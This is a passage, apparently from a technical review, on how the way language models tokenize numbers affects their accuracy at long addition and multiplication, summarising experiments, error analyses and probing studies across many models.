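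Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the performance gap between the bases. Base 10 performed about as well as the other two, even though Pythia's tokenizer groups digits and its earlier training should have favoured larger chunks. Because the gap mostly disappeared with more training, it is unlikely to reflect a hard limit on what the network can do.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of base 10 to token frequency. Each of the ten digits appears at least ten times as often in the training data as a typical token in the other bases. Pairs of digits also appear more often, since there are only 100 to learn to add, compared with a million pairs of three-digit chunks, which is more than the number of examples in the largest training set. Base-10 answers also contain up to three times as many tokens, so those models had more passes and more corrections per answer. The researchers did not tune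 the training settings separately for every combination, and some runs were unstable.

Other comparisons of models trained from scratch gave similar results. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), small models consistently did better with single-digit tokens than with tokens of up to three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports the same result from controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues in 2024.

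A number can be legible to a model without being split into digits. The best method in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* puts a whole number into one token, whose vector encodes the number itself. It was close to perfect on comparisons and single calculations. But methods that use several tokens per number were better at averaging a list of numbers than single-token methods, which have to do the same work in one step.

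### Reading digits and writing digits

A single-digit tokenizer changes both what the model reads and what it writes. To separate these effects, Baeumel and colleagues trained identical four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with either one token per digit or one token per number, and then let the operands and the answer use different schemes. Single-digit tokens improved performance mainly by letting the model produce the answer one digit at a time, and less by showing it the digits of the operands.

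*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes the same point about larger models such as Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens and can therefore leave part of the calculation to later passes. How much it can leave depends on the order of the digits. Baeumel and colleagues put the units digit first in both the operands and the answer, which spreads the carrying over the passes. In the usual order, a single-digit model has to resolve a long carry chain in its first pass, as a chunked model does.

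### Exact match on long products and longer sums

The base affects how fast a model learns, but changing it did not make long multiplication accurate. The table gives exact-match accuracy for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch on the largest data set, with about 5,000 examples for each pair of operand lengths.

| Digits in each operand | Addition | Multiplication |
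|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.0% |

(The low scores for single digits are not as odd as they look, since there are only 100 such problems and half of them were kept for testing.)

The growing number of digit products per column only partly explains the multiplication errors. The model got only 2.5% of answers right when multiplying a ten-digit number by a single digit, even though each column had just one product. It got 91% right when adding two ten-digit numbers. The carries are larger in multiplication, up to 8 in this case, and the model has to compute them before it writes the leading digit.

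An appendix to the same study compares two models meant to represent real use, one with single-digit tokens and one with multi-digit tokens. When they had to give products directly, the single-digit model was better at multiplying a one-digit number by a ten-digit number (95% against 71%). The multi-digit model was far better at multiplying two three-digit numbers (79% against 31%) and two four-digit numbers (48% against 2.5%). Zhou and colleagues write that single digits consistently win, but that fits their word-problem results better than these direct products. The two models may differ in more than their tokens, so this is weak evidence for larger chunks, but it counts against a general rule that single digits are better.

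Addition failed in a different way, when the operands were longer than those in training. A fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model answered none of 5,000 sums correctly when one operand had 11 to 15 digits and the other had 1 to 5.

Many of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were correct sums of numbers with digits left out. Asked for 83186863480 + 3, a base-10 model answered 8318686351, which is the sum of 8318686348 and 3, without the final 0 of the first number. The researchers call this pattern truncated addition, because the model drops any tokens beyond the number it saw in training.

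Another case shows that the model had not ignored the extra digit. For 39682995318 + 2, it answered 3968299534. The first ten digits plus 2 would give 3968299533, and the additional 1 appears to be the carry from 8 + 2 in the true units column. The model included this carry but still added the 2 one column too far to the left. Models trained from scratch were worse at lining up the digits. For 26350789807 + 1, one of them answered 2635079091, which is the first ten digits plus 111, as though it had added the 1 in three columns.

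These are the errors we would expect if alignment fails while the addition of digits still works. Chunking moved the point of failure but did not remove it. A fine-tuned base-1000 model got 90% of sums right when one operand had 11 digits and the other up to 8, although it had trained on numbers of at most ten digits. Ten-digit and 11-digit numbers both take four base-1000 tokens. Accuracy fell to zero once an operand needed a fifth token. The limit was the number of tokens, so larger chunks let the model handle one or two more digits.

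On longer multiplication problems, fine-tuned models in every base got at least one product right, such as 92985744447 × 6, while models trained from scratch got none. Their answers often began and ended correctly but had nonsense in the middle. The first digits can be estimated from the size of the operands, and the last digits depend only on the operands' last digits, but there is no such shortcut for the middle digits.

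### Chunks from the left and from the right

Singh and Strouse provide the best evidence that chunking can cause errors by itself. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which normally split numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, and used commas to force chunking from the right. The tokenizer has no tokens that contain both digits and commas, so it splits 8,302,080 at the commas. The 90 test sums had operands of 7 to 9 digits, so each operand took three number tokens in either direction. Each prompt also contained eight solved examples in the same format.

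With the commas, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 went from 75.6% to 97.8% accuracy, or from 68 correct answers to 88. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%. The weights and the sums stayed the same, so this is a cleaner comparison than one between models trained with different tokenizers.

The familiarity of numbers written with commas does not seem to explain the improvement, since spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well. To test whether the longer text mattered, Singh and Strouse put separators between chunks counted from the left, which gave exactly the same number of tokens, and in another test added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the accuracy of chunks counted from the right, and the separators often lowered accuracy.

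The positions of the errors support the explanation. On a larger set of 1,300 sums, the trouble was concentrated in those whose answer is longer than both operands. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 is one example:

| Chunks | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| From the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

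When numbers are chunked from the left, an extra digit in the answer shifts every chunk boundary by one place. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such sums right. Apart from a few answers of the wrong length or form, its wrong answers all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the second output token. The sizes of the errors in that digit were spread fairly evenly, whereas a missed carry would make it off by one.

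When the answer was as long as at least one operand, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 sums with numbers chunked from the left. In six of the nine length combinations in that group, the operands differ in length, so their chunks don't line up with each other. The model usually added correctly despite this mismatch, but it failed when the answer's chunks lined up with those of neither operand.

The remaining errors look like carrying errors. With chunks from the right, GPT-3.5 made 25 mistakes in 1,300 sums, and in 24 of them the last digit of an output token, which receives the carry from the next token, was off by one. In the group of 900 sums with chunks from the left, 51 of the 56 errors were of this kind.

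Singh and Strouse found that accuracy did not depend on the number of carries in a sum. But that count includes both carries within a chunk, which the model can treat as part of one learned addition, and carries between chunks, which it has to compute from a separate pair of tokens. With single-digit tokens, every carry is between tokens. They therefore suggest that three-digit tokens might even help with longer numbers.

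GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself by rewriting the problem. When the prompt led it to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when it was given the commas. Answering with commas without repeating the problem helped much less. Evidently, when the model hadn't rewritten the problem, it didn't regroup the digits in the passes that produced the answer.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was smaller in GPT-4 and smaller still in its June 2023 version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. Scale and further training seem to partly compensate for badly placed chunk boundaries. GPT-5 still makes errors that vary periodically with the length of the numbers, which may be a trace of the same effect.

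These results are strong evidence against chunking from the left, but they don't show whether single digits are better than well-aligned chunks, because no test used single-digit tokens. Singh and Strouse say the ideal experiment would train the same architecture on the same data and vary only how numbers are tokenized. Even then, three-digit tokens compress numbers, so a model that uses them would train on more text than a single-digit model given the same number of tokens.

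### What a network learns about its number tokens

A chunked model can learn some of the digits within each chunk during training, and without them it could not add well. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read a number's remainder from the vector that a model had learned for it, using the numbers from 0 to 999. The remainder after division by 10, for example, is the last digit, so success means that the vector for 347 clearly encodes the 7.

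Models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters encode a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In a controlled run on web text, a 300-million-parameter transformer scored 85 on the remainder for division by 10, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing every number in the text with a random one, drawn at the usual frequencies, reduced the score to chance. The model therefore learns the last digit from how people use numbers, although the token doesn't show it.

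The tokenizer also matters when a model trains only on arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained one group of transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit chunks, and another group on three-digit sums, with each number as a single token. In the first group, the vectors encoded the remainders almost perfectly with either of two training algorithms. In the second group, the encoding stayed near chance, and one run never learned to answer sums outside its training set.

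The explanation lies in what each output token requires. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the chunks of the operands and the answer, counted from the right, and $\gamma_i$ is the carry that arrives from the next chunk, then

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000 .$$

The model has to learn that chunks wrap around from 999 to 000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 help with this because all three numbers divide 1000. In the three-digit task, no sum exceeded 999, so the chunks never wrapped around and remainders were unnecessary. As predicted, training on sums in base 15 produced vectors that encode remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

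The two tasks differed in more than the tokenizer. There are only about 500,000 different three-digit sums of this kind, and the models saw each about 1,000 times, while the longer task offered far more variety. The result also leaves the carry $\gamma_i$ unexplained, because good vectors for $a_i$ and $b_i$ give the model everything else in the formula, but $\gamma_i$ depends on the chunks further to the right. This fits GPT-3.5's results with commas, where nearly all the remaining errors were off by one at the edge of a token.

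### Bytes and patches

For numbers, byte-level input is nearly the same as single-digit input. A flat byte model, which processes every byte as a separate item, receives 9985+27 as seven symbols in the same order as a model with single-digit tokens, only with different IDs. The models may receive the surrounding words very differently and may have been trained differently, but the byte input itself contains no more information about place value.

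In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, a released model with 27 billion parameters, into a flat byte model. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept all 64 layers, and continued its training, computing the loss on 4.77 gigabytes of text. Their introduction lists the digits of numbers among the things that the old tokenizer hid. Yet they mention that digits already had single-byte tokens in the original model, so the conversion changed how the model reads words but not how it reads digits.

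The scores below are for answers without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems. CUTE tests the ability to spell and to edit letters and words.

| Test | Original | Byte version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4 | 96.0 | −0.4 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.6 | +0.8 |
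| CUTE | 75.2 | 84.0 | +8.8 |

The two differences in mathematics are within the margin of error. The gain on CUTE is expected, since the model now receives individual letters as input. With thinking switched on, the MATH-500 score again showed no clear change, but the GSM8K score fell from 97.0 to 93.0, more than the margin of error. The training data and the longer sequences may explain this drop, since both versions received digits in the same form.

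Access to individual characters did not necessarily help the model locate them by position. In a set of Chinese tasks, the byte version scored 50.5% at swapping characters, up from 13%, but only 24.5% at finding the character in a given position, up from 23%. Chinese characters take three bytes each, which makes counting them harder than counting digits.

None of these tests measures long multiplication. GSM8K and MATH-500 mostly test whether a model can identify which calculations a problem needs, and even without thinking, the model could write thousands of bytes of working. Another test, of very long inputs, included a summation task, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for it and did not run the original model on that test.

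Many byte-level models group bytes into patches, which saves computation. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) built such a model with four-byte patches. After some processing, the model averages the four byte vectors in each patch into one. A stack of 26 layers then processes the patches, and a small two-layer decoder generates the individual bytes, using the last 64 as context.

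For arithmetic, this brings back much of what single digits remove. The patch boundaries depend on where the text starts, so the same sum can split in different ways:

| Text | Patches |
|---|---|
| 9985+27=10012 | 9985 · +27= · 1001 · 2 |
| The same with a space in front | (space)998 · 5+27 · =100 · 12 |

A model with fixed patches is not a fair test of single-digit input. A patch can start anywhere in a number, whereas even left-to-right chunking always starts at the first digit, and one patch can contain the end of one operand and the beginning of the next. The digits in a patch also share a single pass through the large stack, so only the two-layer decoder can compute each one separately. The decoder can see the recent digits one by one, which may help with short sums.

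Maliyawala and Lisal compared their byte model with a subword model whose main stack has the same size and shape. Both had about 350 million parameters and trained on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. The byte model was worse at predicting web text about mathematics, needing 6.1% more bits to encode each byte. After both had the same fine-tuning, the byte model scored 53.7% on letter tasks and the subword model scored 40.0%.

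Neither model was tested on arithmetic, and a model can predict mathematical text well without being able to multiply, because such text consists largely of words and formulas. Each model was also trained only once, their token vectors had different initial values, and the byte model had slightly more parameters.

There is very little direct evidence on how byte-level models handle long arithmetic. The reason to expect flat byte models to fail as single-digit models do is that their inputs are nearly identical. To test this directly, researchers could train a flat byte model and a single-digit model on the same long sums and products. For a model with patches, an even simpler test would be to put a space before each sum and see whether the answers change.

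## Addition and multiplication errors in released models

Researchers usually cannot retrain a released model with a different tokenizer, but its wrong answers give some evidence of what went wrong. Lining up the digits incorrectly produces a very different answer from missing a carry. On long sums, these two errors account for more than half of the mistakes in every model that Bie and colleagues tested without code, whether the model reads digits one at a time or in chunks.

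### Random sums of up to 100 digits

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random numbers, both of that length. They asked each system to write only the sum. The seven systems were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

Formatting explains few of the errors, because the grading was lenient. Bie and colleagues removed commas from each response, picked the string of digits closest to the true sum, and checked whether it matched exactly. A response that gave the right sum followed by a wrong one still counted as correct, but a correct sum with a space inside it did not.

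Most systems that couldn't run code already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, though some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. The version that could run code usually wrote and ran a short Python script. Its few errors came from answering without a script or miscopying the result.

Some of these systems, such as GPT-5, can produce hidden reasoning before they reply, even when told to write only the answer. The test therefore measures the system's final answers, which may have used more computation than one forward pass per answer token.

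### Misalignment and close-carry errors

A misalignment error is an answer that would be correct if one number were shifted relative to the other. For example, a model might answer 555555 + 123456 with 5679006, which is 5555550 + 123456, instead of 679011. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum for some shift of up to ten places. They don't require a longer match because models tend to make further errors later in the answer. A random answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time.

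A close-carry error is a wrong digit immediately to the left of a column that totals 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. Ten is the smallest total that produces a carry, and 9 is one short of it. In 4728 + 3275 = 8003, the hundreds total 10, and starting the answer with 7 is a close-carry error. In 4724 + 3275 = 7999, the hundreds total 9, and the error is starting with 8. Only the leftmost wrong digit counts, because it may cause later digits to be wrong.

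| System | Digits per token | Errors of either type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

(Bie and colleagues inferred the schemes for Claude and Gemini mainly from token counts, which rise by one for every three digits in Claude and for every digit in Gemini.)

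These are shares of each system's errors, so a high figure means that the errors were easy to classify, not that there were many. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignments. Across all models, 8,081 answers fitted only misalignment, 9,347 fitted only a close carry, and only 543 fitted both. Some of the remaining answers were at least 50% too long, and a few ran to thousands of digits.

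The test for misalignment probably misses some cases because it compares only the beginning of the answer with the shifted sums. It can't detect misalignment that starts partway through. Nogueira and colleagues' T5 model made this kind of error when it skipped ten place values in the middle of a 60-digit sum. Some of the 44% of Gemma's errors that fit neither type could have the same cause.

### Single digits compared with chunks

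GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so at other lengths each operand ends in a token of one or two digits. This shorter token is a more likely cause than the shifted answer chunks that led to GPT-3.5's errors. In this test, about 60% of answers are one digit longer than the operands at every operand length, so shifted chunks should affect accuracy about equally at all lengths.

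The rate of misalignment errors also varied with a period of three digits in GPT-4o and Claude, but not in the single-digit models. GPT-4o and Claude most often misplaced an operand by three digits, whereas the Gemini models and Gemma usually misplaced it by one. Each shift is the length of one full token, which suggests that the models line up tokens and, when they misalign them, are usually off by one.

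Even so, the single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, possibly because they have more tokens to align: a 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit chunks. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths may hide part of this benefit.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because all the single-digit models came from Google and all the chunked ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies' models also differ in size, training data, design and how much they reason before answering, any of which could change the number of misalignment errors. The pattern within GPT-5 is better evidence, since only the length of the numbers changes.

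### A formula for independent errors

Close-carry errors usually leave most of the answer intact, so Bie and colleagues tested whether they occur independently. They calculated the probability of a fully correct answer as $(1-p)^n$, assuming that a model gets every ordinary column right and makes an error at each of the $n$ close carries with probability $p$.

A model that handles 98% of close carries correctly ($p = 0.02$) gets only $0.98^{15} \approx 74\%$ of sums right when each sum has $n = 15$ close carries. About one column in five is a close carry, so adding two 75-digit numbers produces about 15 of them. At 100 digits, with about 20 close carries, the chance of a correct sum falls to 67%.

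Under the same assumption, the probability that the first error comes after exactly $i$ correct close carries is $p(1-p)^i$. With $p = 0.02$, the first error occurs on the first close carry in 2% of sums and on the fifteenth in 1.5%.

To test this prediction, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and kept the answers that were either correct or had a close-carry error. They chose $p$ for each model to match its error rate on these sums, so only the positions of the errors tested the formula. The formula matched Gemma 3 27B particularly well. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the last few digits.

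The formula leaves out misalignment, so it describes only a minority of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also predicts that accuracy declines steadily with length, whereas the actual results rise and fall. If $p$ stayed the same at every length, longer sums would fail only because they contain more close carries. Fitting $p$ at a single number of close carries can't show whether $p$ stays constant.

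### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that models get carries wrong because, when writing a digit, they use only that digit's column and the next column to the right. If the next column does not determine the carry, the model guesses. With two operands, this happens only when the next column sums to 9. With more operands, carries can be larger, so more column sums leave the carry undetermined.

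Their example 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 = 808 shows how this fails.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 + 2 + 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The model has to write the hundreds digit first. With a lookahead of one column, it can use only the hundreds sum of 7 and the tens sum of 9. Four units digits add up to at most 36, so they can carry 0, 1, 2 or 3 into the tens. The tens could therefore total anything from 9 to 12, and the carry into the hundreds could be 0 or 1. The model has to guess between 7 and 8, and a random guess is wrong half the time. The units sum of 18 makes the correct digit 8, but the units column is outside the model's lookahead.

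With two operands and random digits, such a model would get about 95% of digits right. With four operands, the next column leaves the carry open 30% of the time, which lowers the figure to 85%. (Baeumel and colleagues give 97.4% and 87.8%, because they treat all possible column sums as equally likely.)

The tests covered Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which use single-digit tokens, and two sizes of Llama 3, which use tokens of up to three digits. The test set for the single-digit models had five groups of 100 three-digit sums with different carries. The percentages below are the shares of sums in which the model got the hundreds digit right.

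| Carries | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens to hundreds only | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Units through tens to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| None, but tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur mostly where the hypothesis predicts, in sums whose tens digits add up to 9. But the models get more of those sums right than a strict one-column lookahead would allow. The carry into the hundreds depends on whether the units carry, as they do in 246 + 155 but not in 256 + 142. A model that ignored the units would guess the same way whether or not they carried, so its accuracies on the two groups would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma 2 9B's to 174%, so both models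 must use some information about the units to predict the hundreds digit. On random two-operand sums, Gemma 2 9B got 98.8% of the leading digits right, which is also above the limit that the hypothesis sets.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal vectors. They used the vectors from just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In the single-digit models, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit to some extent, but they got the units digit right less than 24% of the time in every layer. The researchers conclude that the models disregard the units at this stage. However, a model can represent whether the units produce a carry without representing the units digit of the answer, so it could have some information about the carry that these probes don't detect.

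In a further experiment, researchers altered the activity of neurons in Gemma 2 9B that earlier work had found to contribute to particular digits of an answer. While the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its tens-digit neurons with the activity of the same neurons on 347 + 482 = 829, in which the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such interventions, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. The tens-digit neurons therefore help to determine the carry into the hundreds. This is good evidence that the model looks at least one column ahead, but it doesn't rule out that the model looks further.

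Llama 3 8B got the hundreds digit right in 99% to 100% of the sums in every group, including sums with a carry chain. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it must resolve any carries in a single forward pass. One pass is therefore enough to carry through a column, at least with numbers this short and common.

The problem returned when Llama had to write six-digit answers as two tokens, with the thousands digit at the end of the first. Llama 3 70B got that digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those where a carry came directly from the hundreds, and 48% of those where the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds. Looking ahead only one column explains the drop from 67% to 48%, but not the errors in sums without carries.

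It also can't explain all the errors in sums of many numbers. In an earlier version of the study, Baeumel and colleagues report that Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit right in 79% of four-operand sums but the units digit in only 64%, even though no carry enters the units column. Some units digits may have been wrong because an earlier digit was wrong, since models sometimes adjust the rest of the answer to fit. After wrongly starting 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, for example, they tend to write 391 instead of 301. But at least 15% of the four-operand sums had a wrong units digit and a correct hundreds digit. Adding four digits within a column seems to be difficult even without a carry.

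### Does limited lookahead explain close-carry errors?

A strict one-column lookahead explains only some of the errors that Bie and colleagues classify as close carries. Their definition uses a column's total, which includes the incoming carry, whereas the lookahead hypothesis depends on the column sum before that carry. With two operands, there are four cases:

| Column sum | Carry in | Total | Does the column sum settle the carry out? |
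|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | Yes, there is none |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | No |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes, it is 1 |

In long random sums, columns that sum to 8 or 10 make up about 9 of every 19 close carries. A model with a strict one-column lookahead would make no errors in these columns. Bie and colleagues count all four cases together, so their figures don't show whether real models make errors there.

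Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that covers all four cases. They studied Qwen3-4B, a single-digit model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For any column, the true carry potential is the sum of the digits to its right, read as decimals. For the hundreds in 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, it is

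$$0.47 + 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 1.08 ,$$

so the carry is 1. If the estimate is noisy, it may fall below 1 and the model will miss the carry.

Wen and colleagues model the noise as a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation at about 0.05. With that much noise, a model misses the carry about 5% of the time when the carry potential is 1.08 and about 42% of the time when it is 1.01. A strict one-column lookahead would miss it 50% of the time in both cases if the next column doesn't determine the carry. For two operands, the close carries are exactly the columns with a carry potential from 0.9 up to 1.1, so noise would produce the errors that Bie and colleagues found.

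In Qwen3-4B, off-by-one errors were most common when the carry potential was near a whole number and least common about halfway between whole numbers. The noise formula fitted this pattern fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit. But limited lookahead would also produce most of its errors near whole numbers, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

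Other results from the same study show that the model was good at adding the digits within a column but weaker at carrying. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's last layer, and corrected its answers when the two were inconsistent with the digit it wrote. This gave a digit accuracy of 86.7%. Replacing the probe's column sum with the true one raised accuracy to 90.5%, while replacing the carry instead raised it to 96.0%.

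Columns that sum to exactly 10 are a better test, since a strict lookahead predicts no errors there and noise predicts some. If Baeumel and colleagues chose their digits at random, about 20 of the 100 sums with a carry only from the tens should have tens digits that add to 10. Mistral and Gemma 2 9B got the hundreds digit right in all of them, which is slight evidence for lookahead. But both models also did better than chance when the tens summed to 9, which a strict lookahead could not do. The next column may have the most influence, with a weaker effect from columns further to the right. Sorting the close-carry errors on long sums by column sum would be a much larger test.

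### Multiplication without written working

Models fail at multiplication with much shorter numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models products to complete and allowed at most ten output tokens, which left almost no room for working. These are the results for Gemma 4 E2B, which uses single-digit tokens:

| Digits in the operands | Digit products | Correct answers |
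|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 18% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 11.6% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.6% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.8% |

Multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit number gives a five- or six-digit answer, as does multiplying two three-digit numbers, but the model was over four times as accurate on the 2 × 4 problems. A column in a 3 × 3 problem has up to three products of digits to add, compared with two in a 2 × 4 problem. This suggests that the amount of work per column matters, as well as the length of the answer.

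Accuracy depended on more than whether a model used single-digit tokens. Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma both read numbers one digit at a time, but Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of 3 × 3 products right, about ten times as many as Gemma. Llama 3.2 3B, which reads digits in chunks, scored 25.0% on the whole set, close to Gemma's 28.8%.

The noise formula from addition fitted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line did. Bolton and colleagues point out that the carry potential varies far more in multiplication, where it can reach 17 for two-digit numbers, than in addition with two operands, where it always stays below 2.

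The wrong digits still followed patterns. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the highest columns of the longest products, most errors were off by one. Wrong answers differed from the true product by 1.1% on average, so the model usually got the approximate size right. Gemma did not show the odd-even pattern, so single-digit tokens alone do not produce it.

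Larger models do much better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, without written reasoning, the accuracy of 13 models on four-digit products ranges from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen models read numbers one digit at a time, so that input format is compatible with near-perfect multiplication at four digits.

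Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how accuracy declines as products get harder. They define a product's arithmetic load $C$ as its total number of digits multiplied by its number of non-zero digits. For two $n$-digit numbers without zeros, this is $4n^2$. They then fitted a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 C)}} .$$

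For GPT-5.4 on problems typed as numerals, $\beta_0$ is 11.08 and $\beta_1$ is −0.161. Inserting loads of 36, 64 and 100 gives the curve's estimates for three-, four- and five-digit operands.

| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | Under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | Under 1% |
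| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 18% | Under 1% |

These are rough estimates from fitted curves with an $R^2$ between 0.38 and 0.64, not measured accuracies at each length. They still show no clear advantage for either type of token. Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash read single digits and have about the same scores as GPT-4o, which reads chunks. The larger Qwen model, which also reads single digits, is among the best.

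Accuracy falls too steeply with length to be explained by independent errors at a constant rate. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If GPT-5.4's 68% accuracy at four digits came from a constant chance of error per digit product, its accuracy at five digits would be about 54%. The curve gives less than 1%, and Balter and colleagues confirm that accuracy is often close to zero at loads above 100. Longer products therefore seem to make each step harder as well as adding steps.

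### Newer models and longer answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in the same test up to a load of 100. On harder problems, it began to fail at a load of about 360, as in 1632178320 × 5683473970. It produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took more than an hour, while they took minutes. Its result therefore doesn't show that it could multiply ten-digit numbers without working through intermediate steps.

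*LLM Mental Math*, an informal web test, shows similar progress. Its 15 June 2026 update reports scores of 35 out of 35 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 on multiplying numbers of up to nine digits. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite scored 10. According to the page, no model solved the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, in May 2025. But JavaScript had rounded the expected answer in that earlier test, so a correct answer would not have matched it. The problem is also a well-known curiosity, and its answer may appear in training data.

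In a broader test of algebra and arithmetic, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on products of up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four. All of them failed at 15 digits. Adding long numbers was manageable, which again suggests that the length of the numbers matters less than the amount of computation required.

By November 2026, at least one model was doing much better than this. *Sketchpad* (2026) compares a small model trained to do exact arithmetic with ten others on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The small model answered all of them correctly. The best of the others, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 217 correctly, and its three errors were all in sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. Its token budget was much larger than its answers needed, so this also isn't a test of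 arithmetic without intermediate steps.

GPT-6.1 Sol got at least 18 of the 20 1,000-digit sums right, and each sum has about 190 close carries. If its errors were independent and all occurred at close carries, a 90% success rate would correspond to about one error per 1,800 close carries. *Sketchpad* notes that the three wrong answers were complete and had the same form as the correct ones, so a user could not have recognized them without checking the sums.

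## Small models trained on multiplication

When a released model gets a multiplication wrong, researchers usually don't know what data it was trained on or how much computation went into the answer. They can control both by training a small transformer only on multiplication. In the experiments described here, every digit is its own token, so the errors can't come from grouping several digits into one token.

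Small models have scored anywhere from about 1% to 100% exact-match accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, depending on how researchers trained them.

### Ordinary training stalls on the middle digits

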